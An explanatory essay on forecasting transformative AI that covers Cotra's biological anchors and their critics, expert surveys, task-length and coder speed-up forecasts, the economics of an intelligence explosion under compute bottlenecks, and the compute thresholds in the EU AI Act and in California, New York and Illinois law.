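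The "horizon" in the neural-network anchors is how long a model must act before anyone can tell whether it did well. A language model gets feedback on each word it predicts. A model that plays the computer game StarCraft gets feedback after about ten minutes, when the game is won or lost, and for a model that runs a company, feedback might take years. Longer trials take more computing power, which is why these three anchors differ so much. But Holden Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), points out that many long tasks can be split into short ones. A model that has learned to write a good next sentence can write a whole essay one sentence at a time. Karnofsky, who was Open Philanthropy's chief executive, thought Cotra's treatment of this question made her dates too late.

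The medium-horizon anchor has the largest weight of the six, at 30%. In simplified form, the calculation for it is:

1. The model performs 10^16 FLOP for each second of experience.
2. At about 10 FLOP per parameter, it has 10^15 parameters, thousands of times as many as GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020.
3. Scaling laws for existing models suggest that training a model of this size takes about 10^30 FLOP for each second of horizon.
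4. The middle of the medium range, on a logarithmic scale, is about 32,000 seconds, or nine hours. Training therefore takes 10^30 × 32,000, or about 3 × 10^34 FLOP.

Cotra estimated that a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP in 2020. This training run would then have cost $3 × 10^17, more than 3,000 times what the whole world produces in a year. She expected three trends to make it affordable:

- The price of computing halves about every 2.5 years.
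- Better algorithms halve the number of FLOP required every 2 to 3 years.
- The most expensive training run costs $1 billion in 2025, and spending then doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy.

By 2045 the price would have halved ten times. If better algorithms also halved the computing requirement every 2.5 years, the run would be about a million times cheaper, at $300 billion. If the American economy grew by 3% a year, 1% of its GDP would be about $440 billion by then, so somebody could afford the run, which would have been slightly too expensive a year earlier.

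Cotra gave each anchor a wide probability distribution and combined the distributions according to their weights. The probability of transformative AI by a given year is the share of the combined distribution that falls within the amount of computation somebody could afford by that year. Her trends imply that somebody could afford a training run of about 9 × 10^27 FLOP in 2030, equivalent to 1.4 × 10^29 FLOP with the algorithms of 2020. That is more than the median for the lifetime anchor but far less than the medians for the other anchors. The model gives a probability of only about 8% by 2030, rising to 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Its median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

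### The forecast and the training runs since

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI to 2040 and raised her probability of it arriving by 2036 from 15% to 35%. She had imagined that a transformative model would need to do almost everything people can do in remote jobs, especially scientific research. Her main reason for the change was that she now thought automating most of the work of AI research would be enough, because the resulting progress would soon produce models that could do the rest. A model that only had to do this could be smaller and learn from shorter tasks. She had also underestimated how much computing a dollar bought in 2020, by a factor of nearly ten.

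Cotra's forecast of the size of training runs was very good. Her trends imply that the largest run of 2025 would cost $1 billion and use about 4 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, released that year, used about 5 × 10^26. That is 500 times the computation of a human childhood and youth, yet Grok 4 did not transform the economy, so Cotra was right to reject the unadjusted lifetime figure. But with the algorithms of 2020, the medium-horizon anchor requires 60 million times as much computation as Grok 4 used.

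Better algorithms have closed part of that gap, and Cotra's largest error was underestimating how fast they would improve. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 retrospective, compares her assumptions with Epoch AI's later measurements. She expected algorithmic efficiency to improve by about 30% a year, but it roughly tripled each year. The retrospective puts the growth of effective compute, which combines more FLOP with better algorithms, at 10.7-fold a year, compared with the 3.6-fold she expected.

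GPT-3, the leading training run of 2020, used about 10^23 FLOP, and the medium-horizon anchor was 300 billion times larger. If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, it reaches the anchor in about 21 years, in 2041. If it grows 10.7-fold a year, it gets there in about 11 years, in 2031, provided that companies can keep up the faster growth for that long.

Cotra had relied mainly on a study of image recognition, which found that the compute needed to match a 2012 program had fallen 44-fold in seven years, halving every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't directly measure and improve performance on a task that no model can do yet. Later research found that the measured speed of progress varies about tenfold between tasks. Progress is slower on easy tasks, where researchers have already found most of the improvements, than on the hard tasks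 that leading companies work on. Cotra had written that she spent less time on estimating this progress than on any other part of the model.

Errors in the anchors affect the forecast less than one might expect. An anchor that is a thousand times too high delays the forecast by about five years if effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, and by about three years if it grows 10.7-fold. Small errors in the growth rates have larger effects because they compound every year. The AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn criticized the model for using a single value for each of these rates, which made its probabilities too confident. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, he put other inputs into Cotra's model and got a median for AGI of 2030 or earlier.

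A test that changes several assumptions at once could easily miss this problem. In 2022, Astral Codex Ten changed the weights, assumed faster progress in algorithms, and made hardware, spending and economic growth less favourable. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. This made the model look robust, but some of the changes had cancelled each other out.

### Yudkowsky's objection and the reply

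Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach in a 2021 essay, calling biology-inspired timelines "the trick that never works". Earlier estimates in the tradition of Moravec and Kurzweil had mostly put AGI between 2010 and 2030. Cotra agreed that those forecasts were too early, because they counted the computing power needed to run a brain-like program but not the computing power needed to find one, which her anchors tried to include.

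Yudkowsky thought this didn't solve the problem. How much computing a task needs depends on the method, and nobody yet knew which method would produce general intelligence. The brain's 10^15 FLOP/s is the figure for one design, which evolution happened to find, and a different design might need far more or far less. Astral Codex Ten illustrates the objection with a Victorian scientist who notices that the moon travels through space and concludes that ships will too once they are as big as the moon. Yudkowsky also expected people to search hard for better methods, so if existing ones would take until the 2050s, somebody would probably find a quicker one first.

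Karnofsky replies in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* (2021) that the model is more useful for bounding the date of powerful AI than for predicting it exactly. Training a gigantic network by trial and error is a crude and expensive way to build a powerful AI. If it would work with a certain amount of compute, a cleverer method could only bring the date forward. Our ignorance of future algorithms is therefore a reason to expect powerful AI sooner than the model predicts, and does not support the view that it is centuries away. Epoch AI calls the result a "soft upper bound".

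The bound is soft because the crude method might not work at any affordable scale. A company that could pay for 3 × 10^34 FLOP would also need suitable data and a way to let the model practise important tasks an enormous number of times, and Karnofsky accepts that this could be prohibitively difficult. The bound is also little help to someone deciding whether to prepare for powerful AI in the next five years, since it doesn't rule out any early date. The model's defenders also used it to estimate a particular date. Cotra's median was the same as the report's, and Karnofsky wrote that his best guesses were similar.

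Events since then support part of each position. Companies progressed by building larger data centres and training larger networks of a familiar kind, as Cotra had assumed. The closest thing to a new method was models that reason at length before answering, which arrived in 2024. Cotra's model had no term for the extra compute they use after training, but according to Astral Codex Ten, the change is too small to be the break that Yudkowsky predicted. Yudkowsky was right that Cotra's date was too late. Her largest error concerned algorithms, which he had said nobody could forecast from biology. But algorithms improved in gradual steps that researchers could measure, so correcting one growth rate in her model produces a date close to those that many forecasters now give. This is good evidence against Yudkowsky's view that the approach was worthless.

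Nobody can fully judge the forecast yet, because economic growth hasn't become ten times faster. The bound has held in the sense that events since 2020 have moved most forecasts earlier.

### Asking experts about intelligence

A forecaster who thinks in terms of intelligence can ask experts when machines will match or surpass people, but the answers depend heavily on the wording. In 2024, AI Impacts, a research group led by Katja Grace, published a survey of researchers who had presented work at leading AI conferences. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by 2047, defined as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It gave a 50% chance of "full automation of labor", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, by 2116.

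An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that are better at every task should also be better at every occupation, and consistent answers would put the two dates close together. The respondents belonged to the same group of researchers, so different evidence about AI can't explain the 69-year gap. The word "occupation" may have made people think of nurses and judges, whose work depends on trust and responsibility, while "task" may have made them think of something more like a test.

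The later date offers limited reassurance because full automation requires AI to succeed in *every* occupation. An AI that surpassed most programmers, lawyers and biologists, but not therapists, would not meet that standard and could still be very dangerous.

Different definitions of AGI do not explain all of the disagreement. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) gave 111 experts the same definition of AGI, as AI that is better at research in science, technology, engineering and mathematics than the best human scientists. Of these experts, 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, while the others disagreed or were neutral. When asked on a five-point scale whether existing machine learning methods can produce AGI, safety researchers averaged 3.6 and academics 2.4. The exact figures are unreliable because only about ten of the respondents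 were safety researchers and only a tenth of the people Field contacted replied.

How much the definition matters also depends on how fast one expects AI to improve. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives a 50% chance that AI will take less than four years to go from being capable of nine in ten knowledge-work jobs to clearly surpassing the greatest human geniuses in nine fields out of ten, and a 75% chance that it will take less than ten years. If this estimate is right, a forecaster who picks the wrong definition will be off by only a few years. Someone who expects slow progress could put the two milestones generations apart.

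### Task length and research speed

Cotra had considered forecasting by plotting what AI could do over the years and extending the line. Compute has a unit, but she told Filan that people couldn't agree on how to measure AI's abilities, which was why she preferred to forecast from biology. Some said that AI had automated 0.1% of jobs and was a thousand years from automating them all. Others said that it had solved vision, hearing and language, and that researchers only had to combine them.

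Researchers have since found units for ability too. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures the software tasks a model can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) extrapolated the growth in task length. If task length doubled every 170 days, models would complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability in about four years. That is 8.6 doublings, or a 390-fold increase, which implies a starting point of about 26 minutes.

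Task length describes what a finished model can do, while Cotra's horizon is how long a model waits for feedback during training. Astral Codex Ten treats the two as the same when it concludes that METR's results rule out the anchor based on seconds. But a model might learn from short exercises and then complete long tasks, as Karnofsky's essay example suggests.

By summer 2026 the AI Futures Project preferred measuring how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading AI companies to measuring the length of tasks AI can complete. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts an "Automated Coder", an AI so good at programming that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Nobody knows how long a task such an AI would have to complete, but it is easier to estimate how much it would speed up the work.

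The simplest version of the method subtracts 1 from the current speed-up and assumes that the remainder doubles at a constant rate. (A speed-up of 1 means that AI makes no difference.) Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, estimated that the speed-up was 2, that the remainder doubled every 5 months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a speed-up of 20. The remainder then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. On these estimates, the Automated Coder would arrive in spring 2028.

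The estimate of the current speed-up is uncertain. A METR study estimated it at between 1.04 and 1.2, although METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4 in an internal survey in April 2026, which may well be too high. With Kokotajlo's other two estimates, the Automated Coder is 33 months away if the speed-up is 1.2 and 13 months away if it is 4. A large disagreement about how useful AI is today therefore changes the date by less than two years, and the assumption that the doubling will continue matters more.

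The project also extrapolates task length and the revenue of the leading AI company, and Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because he chose the inputs for all three, and the update acknowledges that its authors may have favoured numbers that fit their existing views. A more cautious colleague gave a 60% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. These forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. They can't be compared directly with Cotra's 2052, since an AI could replace programmers without making the whole economy grow ten times faster.

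These forecasts still use compute. In the full version of the AI Futures Project's model, growth in effective compute drives progress, and forecasters estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need from the speed-up, revenue or task length. Cotra had to estimate the required compute from brains and evolution because no AI system in 2020 was close enough to the target for forecasters to measure the remaining gap.

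Forecasters are also less confident that the size of a training run determines what a model can do. The AI Futures Project's update calls this idea "increasingly fraught". Redwood Research observed in 2025 that GPT-5 probably did not start from a much better pretrained model than its predecessors, which suggested that OpenAI was gaining more from reinforcement learning than from further pretraining. AI also now contributes to the research that makes each FLOP more useful. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives this help as one reason to expect faster progress in 2026 than in 2025. A forecaster who extends past trends in computing power will miss this effect, because people did nearly all the research in the years those trends cover.

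## Predicting how fast AI could improve itself: algorithms against hardware

AI that helps with AI research brings the next model sooner, and the next model may help more. I. J. Good's intelligence explosion is the extreme case of this loop. Whether it can happen depends on what limits AI research. If human researchers mostly lack time to think, millions of AIs doing research would remove that limit. If human researchers mostly lack computing power for experiments, the AIs would spend much of their time waiting for chips.

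### Bostrom's formula and Benthall's objection

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom expressed the speed of the process as a fraction:

rate of gain in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that developers or the system itself put into making the system more intelligent. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2015) points out that Bostrom gave no units for any of these quantities. The formula still shows what the argument depends on.

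Suppose a system starts with an intelligence of 1 and supplies all the effort itself, so that optimization power equals its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays at 1, intelligence grows exponentially and reaches about 22,000 after ten units of time. But recalcitrance may rise as the easy improvements run out. If it equals 1 plus the system's intelligence, growth approaches a constant rate, and intelligence reaches only about 9 after ten units.

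Benthall counts exponential growth as an explosion. Economists who study the question usually call growth an explosion only if the percentage growth rate keeps rising while the number of chips and human researchers stays the same.

Benthall proposed working out recalcitrance for particular tasks rather than for intelligence in general. He chose prediction, because hacking, manipulating people and improving oneself all require it. A system that predicts by updating its beliefs on evidence can calculate more accurately until its calculations are exact, and faster until it reaches the limit of its hardware. Better starting assumptions would also help, but without evidence it has no intelligent way to choose them. It can also use better data, which it has to collect from the world. Benthall concluded that a system can't become explosively more intelligent just by rewriting its own code, and that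 people worried about AI should turn to policy on data.

These limits matter only if a system is close to them. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, so the algorithms of a few years ago were far from the limit of their hardware. The point about starting assumptions is also weaker for AI research than for a single isolated agent. An AI that has helped to train a thousand models has evidence about which assumptions work and can build those into the next model. Benthall's method has held up better than his conclusion, because it turned a question about intelligence into questions about hardware and data, which later researchers tried to answer with numbers.

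### Davidson's takeoff model

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, extended Cotra's model to cover this feedback. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, asks how long it will take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. His model follows the effective compute of the largest training run:

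effective compute = quality of algorithms × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

Davidson's best guess was that, with the algorithms of 2020, training an AI to do 20% of tasks would take 10^32 FLOP and training one to do all tasks would take 10^36. Effective compute would therefore have to grow 10,000-fold during takeoff. The evidence for this figure is weak. GPT-3 used about 300 times as much compute as GPT-2, and Davidson guessed that two more improvements of that size might be enough, which suggests a factor of about 100,000. Brain size suggested a factor of only about 100, since he estimated, "extrapolating heroically", that a brain ten times as large would add 120 IQ points. So even a model based on compute relies on a measure of intelligence to estimate what more compute would achieve.

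In the model, AI takes over a growing share of the tasks in software research, hardware research and the wider economy. If only people did the research, effective compute would grow about threefold a year and takeoff would last eight years. When AI does half of the research tasks, people can do twice as much work on the other half, so total research doubles if AI keeps pace on its half. If AI does far more, research grows further, but the tasks that still need people limit the gain, and Davidson's best guess is that the total can't exceed eight times the original. With three quarters of the tasks automated, the range is from 4 to 64 times.

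More research brings better algorithms and cheaper chips, and a richer economy can spend more on training, so the next training run is larger and the resulting AI automates more tasks. In Davidson's simulations, this feedback makes takeoff about 2.5 times as fast. With his best-guess inputs, takeoff lasted five years. When he varied the inputs to reflect his uncertainty, the median was about three years, with a 10% chance of less than ten months and a 10% chance of more than twelve years. He expected the step from AGI to superintelligence to take less than a year, because AGI would multiply the effort going into software research by more than ten.

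Davidson followed Cotra in assuming slow progress in algorithms. At the 10.7-fold annual growth in effective compute that later measurements suggest, a 10,000-fold increase takes about four years even if AI doesn't speed it up. But the 10,000-fold figure is still a guess, and Davidson's model leaves out data and the delays between developing an AI and using it. The model forecasts the share of tasks that AI automates, which is at best a rough guide to danger, and it can't predict when an AI will become superhuman at deception or whether it will be hostile.

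### A hundred times the researchers, the same chips

Davidson expected the supply of compute for experiments to limit software research to some extent. The size of that limit has become the main dispute about an intelligence explosion, because AI could multiply the number of researchers within months, while new chip factories take years to build.

Economists describe such a limit with a production function, a formula for how much output one gets from given inputs. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard one. If thinking labour (L) and experimental compute (K) have equal weight, it is:

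research output = [½ K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily labour and compute can replace each other. Enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute if σ is above 1, but not if it is below 1.

Suppose a laboratory has K and L both equal to 1, so that output is also 1. AI then multiplies the thinking labour by 100, and the number of chips stays the same.

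1. If the two substitute easily, with σ = 2, the formula becomes (½√K + ½√L)². Output rises to (0.5 + 5)², or about 30.
2. If they substitute poorly, with σ = 0.5, the formula becomes 1 ÷ (½/K + ½/L). Output rises to 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.005), or about 1.98. A million times as much labour would still not bring it above 2.

In the laboratory where labor can easily substitute for compute, the extra researchers plan each experiment carefully, test ideas on tiny models and discard bad ones before they use much compute. In the other laboratory, the extra researchers have plenty of good ideas but can't find out which ones work until a chip is free.

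Whitfill and Wu show that whether software alone can produce an explosion depends on σ. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires each improvement in algorithms to make the next one easier to find. Human researchers working at a constant rate would then eventually have caused an explosion anyway, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible. If σ is above 1, an explosion is possible as long as ideas don't become harder to find too quickly.

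### Why the estimates of substitutability conflict

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over those years compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought much more compute per employee, as we would expect if they could easily replace people with compute. Whitfill and Wu's estimate of σ is 2.58.

They then assumed instead that the input that matters is the number of experiments a company can afford to run on models nearly as large as the best current ones, since researchers may need models of that size to test their ideas. The price of each operation fell, but the leading models grew so quickly that the price of a full-size experiment rose faster than wages. With this input, the estimate of σ is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable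 from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

The same 27 observations therefore support opposite conclusions, and both are uncertain. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed that each company's was always a third of its training compute. That assumption fixes the number of full-size experiments in advance, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The ratio is also in doubt, because Epoch AI has estimated that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs took 10%. This wouldn't affect the estimates if the ratio was wrong by the same factor every year, but it would if the factor changed over time.

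Others have chosen values between these extremes. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers a σ of about 0.83, at which unlimited AI labour could speed up software progress about 30-fold at most. The formula gives these increases in research output:

| Substitutability (σ) | Labour × 100 | Labour × 10,000 | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
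| 2.58 (Whitfill and Wu, all research compute) | 35 | 3,200 | No limit |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | No limit |
| 0.83 (Forethought) | 6 | 15 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 (Whitfill and Wu, full-size experiments, rounded) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A hardware limit is therefore not necessarily reassuring. At 30 times the normal speed, a decade of progress in algorithms would take four months. The laboratory would eventually hit the limit, but people might have lost control well before then.

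The companies' ratio of compute to staff has changed enormously without either input becoming useless. This is some evidence against the lowest values of σ, because it would be surprising if σ for ordinary compute were close to zero. The argument is weaker if the scarce input is full-size experiments.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, used a value of 0.61, with a range from 0 to 0.83. This figure doesn't settle the dispute, because it measures how well one research task can replace another. Tadepalli took it from an Epoch AI model of automation, and such models rely on estimates of how machinery replaces labour across the whole economy. He also leaves out experimental compute. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), including Whitfill and Wu themselves, call Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive.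 Ho and Whitfill had already argued in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the debate rested on shakier data and assumptions than most people realised.

### Whether the loop sustains itself

Even where chips don't hold research back, AI may not improve fast enough to keep the self-improvement loop going. Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, distinguishes improvements in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from improvements in efficiency, the amount of work a given number of chips can do on those tasks. Many economic models treat the two as interchangeable, which implies that enough first-year computer-science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In Tadepalli's model, neither can replace the other. If only efficiency improves, human researchers become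 the bottleneck, and if only capability improves, a fixed number of AI workers must cover more and more tasks.

He estimates that each doubling of cumulative research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, just above the minimum of 2 needed for progress to accelerate. His estimate for capability exceeds its own threshold by a wider margin. When he varied the inputs across the published evidence, both thresholds were met in 49% of simulations. He warns that this isn't the probability of an explosion, and a shortage of experimental compute would lower the figure. The simulations are more useful for showing what researchers should measure. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the result, while knowing how easily research tasks substitute for one another would remove only 2%.

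Cunningham and colleagues ask how much more productive AI research becomes when models improve by one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. A 10% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises a model's score by about 0.6 points. For progress to sustain itself, those 0.6 points must make research roughly 10% more productive, which is about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than a model that Anthropic released in February 2025. Even if researchers went from no benefit to the fourfold speed-up reported in Anthropic's staff survey, which is probably an overestimate, the gain was only about 9% per point. Progress was therefore probably not self-sustaining over that period. But 9% is an average, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is increasing, so it may have been higher by the end of the period.

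### What TasteVal measured

Researchers use less compute if they choose their experiments well. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill, which is part of what AI researchers call "research taste". Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight open-ended problems of the kind AI companies work on, such as choosing training data for a language model. The AI under test designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI, the same one in every trial, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use a single Nvidia H100 chip for 40 hours. The pair also gave 24 human experts the same coding assistant and limits, and kept the best human attempt at each problem for comparison.

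Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts, meaning that it typically needed about 17 hours of computing to reach a score that took them 40. The uncertainty is large, from 1.15 to 4.37 times, because results differed greatly between problems. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. The efficiency of the leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, and every 14 months before that.

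This is direct evidence that better thinking can replace some experimental compute. In the laboratory with σ = 0.5, a hundred times as much labour only doubled output. If the researchers also got 2.3 times as much out of each hour of computing, output would rise to 1 ÷ (0.5/2.3 + 0.005), or about 4.5. The limit on output would rise from 2 to 4.6, and it would keep rising as long as taste improved. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Project's model, with Kokotajlo's other estimates, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, since it assumes that the trend continues and that the kinds of taste they didn't measure, such as choosing which problems to work on, improve just as fast.

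The trend can't continue forever on these problems, because even a perfect researcher has to run at least one experiment. If the winning experiment takes 5 of the 40 hours, nobody can be more than eight times as efficient as an expert who needed all 40. Measured by their final scores within 40 hours, models improved at a steady rate, doubling every 14.6 months from 2023 onwards. Most of the recent acceleration was therefore in reaching good results sooner, rather than in reaching better ones.

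Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. Their test also bears on Benthall's argument, because a researcher who can predict an experiment's result doesn't have to run it. Random variation between runs makes perfect prediction impossible, so Benthall was right that accuracy has a limit. But the best models had closed only about half the gap between a simple guess and that limit, which leaves considerable room for improvement without new hardware.

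The conditions were also easier than those inside an AI company, because models could check their scores quickly and reliably. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by about half, although four problems are too few to establish the size of the drop. None of the 540 submissions they classified contained a component new to the research literature. The human submissions contained none either, so the lack of novelty may be due to the problems and the 40-hour limit as much as to the models.

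The main obstacle to applying these results to the dispute about hardware is scale. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 chips, while TasteVal used one at a time. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* reports that the improvements most helpful to large models also take the most compute to find and check. Cunningham and colleagues cite research in which algorithms for the first stage of training improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If this pattern is inherent to algorithms, researchers with a fixed number of chips will run out of useful discoveries. But it may exist because companies were building ever larger models and so looked for methods that work at large scale. If their supply of chips stopped growing, they would look for other methods.

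### What to watch for

Someone who thinks in terms of computation will watch how many chips AI companies have and what they use them for. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, which suggests that AI was taking on a great deal of research work. But people most often track the size of training runs, which would not reveal an explosion driven by software, because such an explosion by definition needs no extra compute. Noticing one would require tracking algorithmic efficiency, or a result that depends on it, such as the pretraining loss that OpenAI has proposed to limit.

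Someone who thinks in terms of intelligence will watch for AI that can do everything a human researcher does, including having original ideas. That could be the wrong sign to wait for. In Tadepalli's model, progress can explode while a shrinking share of the research still needs people, and in Cunningham and colleagues' model, progress can slow down even after AI has automated all of it. AI might also improve rapidly at research with quick, clear results and much more slowly at everything else. Someone waiting for general intelligence could dismiss this as narrow progress, but the same AI might also improve rapidly at hacking, which has quick, clear results too.

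Both observers need information that only the companies have. Cunningham and colleagues ask the companies to publish how fast their algorithms improve and how they divide research spending between staff, data, experiments and running AI. The best test of a hardware limit would be to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, but that is expensive. A cheaper test is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If managers said that twice the researchers would barely help, that would be good evidence of a hardware limit, at least for their current research.

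## Laws that draw the line in training compute: the EU and California

The European Union and California both set legal thresholds based on the size of a training run, although that size would not reveal an intelligence explosion driven by software. The EU's AI Act, which has taken effect in stages since August 2024, sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026 with a threshold of 10^26. A developer who crosses the threshold takes on duties, such as testing the model or publishing a safety plan. Neither law stops anyone from training a larger model, unlike proposals to slow AI down by capping training runs.

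Some well-known models fall between the two thresholds. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. By the 6 × N × D rule, its training took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, above the European threshold and below the Californian one.

### The EU's presumption of systemic risk

The EU's AI Act uses training compute only as evidence of a model's capabilities. The Act regulates "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", a category for models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because that is hard to judge, the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has such capabilities. According to Rijo's *Explaining frontier model* (2026), European Commission guidelines also set a much lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, above which they treat a model that generates text, images or video as general-purpose.

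A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the higher threshold, and can argue in the notification that its model is an exception. For instance, a company that used 2 × 10^25 FLOP on a poor method could submit test results showing that its model is years behind the leading models. If the Commission isn't persuaded, the duties apply.

The Commission can also apply the rules to a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. It can do this on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. The Act lists the evidence to consider, including the number of parameters, the training data, benchmark results and the number of users. A developer can ask the Commission to reconsider that decision after six months. The Commission can also change the threshold without a new Act.

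According to Heim and Koessler, the developer of a model in this category must evaluate it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the computers it runs on from attack. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### California's two thresholds

SB 53 defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, and this is not a presumption that a developer can rebut. As the National Law Review explains, the heaviest duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

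Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or substantially changes an old one. A large developer must also publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, meaning those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It must give the state confidential summaries of its assessments of the risk from using its models internally. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if the danger is imminent.

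These duties are much lighter than the EU's. SB 53 sets no standard for the framework, and the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee notes that developers only have to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. Legislators responded to opponents of an earlier, stricter version by dropping a requirement for independent audits, raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and excluding all models below the compute threshold, according to the same committee (2025). They also removed the Attorney General's power to adjust which developers the law covers, so only the legislature can now do that.

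### The other American laws

The 10^26 figure comes from an executive order that President Biden issued in October 2023. It required companies to tell the federal government about training runs above that size, share their safety test results, and report how they protected their models from theft. For models trained mainly on biological data, the order used a threshold a thousand times lower. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but state law still uses the figure.

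New York and Illinois have since followed California. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's report for the American Enterprise Institute, treats the three laws as variations on the same approach, built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. It differed considerably from SB 53 until an amendment in March 2026 brought it into line, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. Illinois passed SB 315 in July 2026 with the same scope and definitions, and Dunne (2026) notes that it is the first American law to require independent audits of AI companies' safety practices.

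| Law | Threshold | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP, with exceptions and additions by the Commission | Notification, evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, security |
| California, all frontier developers | 10^26 | Transparency reports |
| California, large developers | 10^26 and $500 million in revenue | The above, plus a published framework and summaries of internal risks |
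| New York | 10^26 and $500 million in revenue | Similar to California, with a state oversight office |
| Illinois | As in California and New York | Similar duties, plus independent audits |
| US order of 2023 (revoked) | 10^26, or 10^23 for biological models | Notification, shared test results, reports on security |

Bailey thinks mandatory transparency is the right place to start, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. The same reasoning counts against these laws' compute threshold, a fixed number whose meaning changes every year.

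### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler make the most careful case for starting with compute anyway. Developers can calculate it in advance, outsiders can check it, and a company that evades the threshold by cutting its compute will usually get a weaker model.

A compute threshold also spares small companies, because training runs that use more compute cost more. Suppose a developer rents Nvidia H100 chips for $2 an hour each, and each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours and costs $14 million. A run of 10^26 costs $140 million, and one of 10^27 costs $1.4 billion, not counting salaries and earlier experiments. A company that can pay $140 million for one training run can afford to write a safety report.

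Heim and Koessler want regulators to use the compute threshold only to decide which models to examine, and to base developers' obligations on tests of each model's capabilities.

This argument justifies false alarms better than it justifies misses. By June 2025, Epoch AI had counted 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP, from 12 developers. If only three of them were dangerous, regulators and companies would have examined thirty harmless models, which is tolerable. But if another dangerous model had used 5 × 10^24 FLOP, the filter would have missed it. Heim and Koessler acknowledge such cases and expect other laws to deal with some of them. The EU can also designate such a model if somebody notices it, but SB 53 has no equivalent provision.

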